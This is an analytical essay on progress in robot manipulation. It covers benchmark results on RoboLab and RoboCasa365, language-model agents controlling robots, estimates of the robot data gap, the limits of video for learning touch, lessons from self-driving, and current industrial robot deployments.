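*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 120 simulated tasks that involve picking up and placing objects. The models had learned only from real robots, so they couldn't have adapted to the simulator's quirks. The best of the five models in the original test, π0.5, scored 28.0 percent.

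Newer models do much better on RoboCasa365. *Axiom-0* (2026) reproduces the public leaderboard from 3 October 2026, and *ZimaBlue* (2026) gives detailed results for another new model.

| Model | Single skills (%) | Familiar combinations (%) | New combinations (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| ZimaBlue | 78.1 | 50.4 | 16.5 | 49.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 32.1 | 57.4 |
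| Paimon-0 | 79.3 | 55.8 | 36.7 | 58.1 |

The best score on new combinations in the original paper was 4.4 percent. Models improved on that about eightfold within months, but they still fail nearly two thirds of the time. An average can also hide poor transfer. ZimaBlue's overall score is not far behind Paimon-0's, but its score on new combinations is less than half as high.

Two models have slightly higher reported totals. Axiom-0 scored 62.3 percent in its developers' own evaluation. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reports 62.6 percent, but that model first trained on all 50 target tasks, so none of the combinations was new to it. The leaderboard is also a limited test of transfer. According to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), it uses the kitchens meant for training, so the "new" tasks take place in familiar kinds of rooms.

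### Language models that control robots

Agents built on language models have overtaken conventional robot models on RoboLab. In mid-November 2026, two of these agents led NVIDIA's leaderboard for the test, AMP1 with 86.0 percent and another with 57.1 percent. The best VLA scored 49.2 percent, and π0.5 was still at 28.0 percent. The rankings closely match those of a test with real robots, so the results probably don't depend only on the simulator.

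*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that AMP1 scored 82.8 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, without training on the test or practising its tasks beforehand. Different agent software with the same Opus model scored only 25.3 percent on 30 of the tasks. Those 30 may have been harder than average, but the gap is so large that the software connecting a model to a robot must matter a great deal.

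In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated arm directly and succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on ten RoboLab tasks. π0.5, a model trained on robot data, succeeded in 18. A combination of the two succeeded in 46, so adding π0.5 didn't help Astra here.

Fifty trials are enough to establish a difference that large, but not to distinguish 49 from 46. In an example from NVIDIA, about 1,000 trials narrow the uncertainty to plus or minus two percentage points. The company notes that most published robot tests use too few trials to tell two models apart.

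The pattern also appears on RoboDojo, a test of two-armed robots. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes RoboDawn, a system that gives a vision-language model control of a robot. Without training on the tasks, RoboDawn succeeded in 35.7 percent of attempts, compared with 19.3 percent for a model trained on the full set of demonstrations. One demonstration raised RoboDawn's rate to 47.2 percent. It also benefited from more chances to act. Without a demonstration, lowering the limit from 240 commands to 60 reduced its success rate to 23.7 percent.

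These results are a serious problem for the claim that general physical skill requires a large fleet of robots. Companies developed Opus and Astra mainly for computer work, yet both handle unfamiliar objects better than models that specialise in controlling robots. However, RoboLab mostly involves moving rigid objects in scenes where nothing else moves. A robot can do well on these tasks by understanding the instruction and trying again after a mistake. Folding a shirt or threading a cable requires much finer control, and a language model's knowledge may help less there.

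### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots have far too little data to repeat the success of language models. He put the gap at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model. LeCun's estimate of the reading time is fairly close, at 170,000 years for eight hours a day, or about 57,000 years without a break.

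To see what the gap would mean for a fleet, suppose 10,000 robots each collect ten hours of data a day:

10,000 × 10 × 365 = 36.5 million hours a year

100,000 years × 8,760 hours ÷ 36.5 million = 24 years

The answer depends heavily on the source of the data. The table includes Generalist's collection rate of 10,000 hours a week in November 2025 and LeCun's estimate of how much video people upload to YouTube.

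| Source | Hours a year | Time to collect 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist in November 2025 | 520,000 | 1,700 years |
| 10,000 robots, ten hours a day | 36.5 million | 24 years |
| 100,000 people with recording devices, 2,000 hours a year | 200 million | 4.4 years |
| New YouTube videos | 280 million | 3.1 years |
| 1 million robots, ten hours a day | 3.65 billion | 3 months |

A big enough fleet could therefore close the gap within months, but someone would first have to pay for a million robots useful enough to run all day. Customers won't buy that many until the robots have the skills that the data is supposed to provide. Recording people at work avoids this problem, and so does video, though most videos don't show people handling objects in enough detail to learn from.

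Reading time is also an odd unit for a robot's experience. Generalist's half a million hours equal 57 years, about 1,750 times less than Goldberg's figure. But GEN-1.5 produces 100 movement commands a second, and at that rate the same hours contain 180 billion steps. LeCun's 10 trillion tokens of text are only 56 times as many. Neither ratio measures the missing knowledge well, for the same reason that LeCun's byte counts don't.

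Simulation can produce data faster than robots or people can, but results so far are mixed. *RoboCasa* (2024) found that performance rose steadily with more synthetic data, but in its larger successor, RoboCasa365, adding synthetic data made performance worse. Simulation did help a real robot. Nasiriany and colleagues trained a model on 140 demonstrations of four tasks in a real kitchen, and it succeeded 61.8 percent of the time. A version also trained in simulated kitchens succeeded 79.8 percent of the time.

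The gap would matter less if robots didn't need to learn everything from physical data. Astra and Opus can already identify a mug and work out which way up it should go. A robot built on such a model might need physical data mainly for what text and pictures leave out, which could be a small part of the 100,000 years.

### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 against teaching humanoids dexterity through videos of people, because video doesn't capture touch. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether the object has begun to slip. Two people holding an egg can look the same on camera even if one is about to crush it and the other is about to drop it.

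If Brooks is right, more hours of video wouldn't supply the missing information about touch. A model could still infer some of it, because a sponge changes shape when someone squeezes it and a sliding glass moves relative to the fingers. But a hand can hide the point of contact, and stiff objects barely change shape.

Robot-learning researchers have two replies, one of which is to record more than video. Generalist's demonstrators use handheld grippers, which record their movements as well as video. Generalist argues that this produces faster and more fluid demonstrations than remote control, where the operator can't feel the object. It says GEN-1.5 takes in other sensor data besides video, but doesn't specify whether that includes touch. People adjust their grip in response to what they feel through the gripper, so the recorded movements contain some information about touch even if no sensor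 measures it.

The other reply is to point to what robots can already do. Rivière and Denain describe a ByteDance robot that threads shoelaces through eyelets 83 percent of the time, and a Physical Intelligence robot that unlocks a door with a key. The designer of the key challenge called it "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". These robots show that some delicate work is possible with limited touch information, but they are about five times slower than people and haven't demonstrated these skills with other shoes or locks.

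Brooks's argument is therefore more convincing for dexterity in general than for any one task. With enough practice, a robot can learn how a particular key behaves and get by without feeling it. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar key in the dark has no such practice and relies on touch. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, one with touch data and one without, and compare how well they handle new objects.

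### What driving can show

Self-driving cars have had much longer than humanoids to learn from deployment, and are now in wide use. Rivière and Denain consider navigation the most mature ability of autonomous robots. They explain that it's more forgiving than handling objects, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Navigation also avoids most contact with objects, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world. Success in driving is therefore weak evidence that the same approach will work for handling objects.

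Tesla has collected data from a very large number of cars that customers own and supervise, and it relies mainly on cameras. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, built a much smaller fleet of driverless taxis that run in selected areas and use detailed maps, lasers and radar as well as cameras.

Waymo offered driverless rides before Tesla despite having far fewer cars and driving far fewer miles, which is good evidence that data alone doesn't decide the outcome. But the comparison doesn't show why Waymo was ahead. Its advantage could come from its sensors, its maps, its choice of easier areas or its willingness to spend more on each car. Supervised miles also aren't comparable to driverless miles, because a supervised car gets through some situations only because a person takes over.

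A large fleet has an advantage with rare events. If a hazard appears once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles will encounter it about ten times, and one that drives 10 billion will encounter it about 1,000 times. A company could measure how much this helps by training copies of one driving model on different numbers of miles and testing them in a city none had seen. It would have to keep the sensors and maps the same for every copy.

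A car that could drive anywhere would still have learned only one kind of task. Tesla is a natural place to look for wider transfer because it also builds the humanoid robot Optimus. Rivière and Denain describe a demonstration in a controlled training warehouse, where Optimus picked up a rubbish bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in. There is no evidence that it could do the same elsewhere, and the demonstration doesn't show that experience with cars helped. Demonstrating transfer would require comparing two versions of the robot, only one of which had also trained on driving data.

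### Robots already at work

Amazon has deployed over a million robotic units in its warehouses, according to Rivière and Denain, but most have limited autonomy. Such deployment can make a warehouse more productive without giving any robot general skill, because the company designs the building and the task around the machine. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which chooses its own movements, handles many kinds of goods at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and can hardly move from its position.

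Robots for other jobs are similarly specialised. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines. Machines from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99 percent judged acceptable, but towels are much easier to fold than the mix of items in a family's laundry basket.

Humanoids have done less so far. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses some to insert connectors into battery packs, and says they are 99 percent reliable and as fast as people. Flexible cables make this job hard for a robot, but the company hasn't shown that the robots can do other jobs. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent, about four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain knew of no commercial use of that skill in February 2026, and they think a humanoid is rarely the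 best shape for industrial work.

The number of humanoids in factories would therefore be a poor measure of general skill, even if it grew quickly. Ten thousand robots that connect battery packs for ten hours a day may collect 36.5 million hours of data a year, but nearly all of it will show the same few movements. It would be more informative to measure how many demonstrations a robot needs to learn its second job, compared with an identical robot that never did the first.
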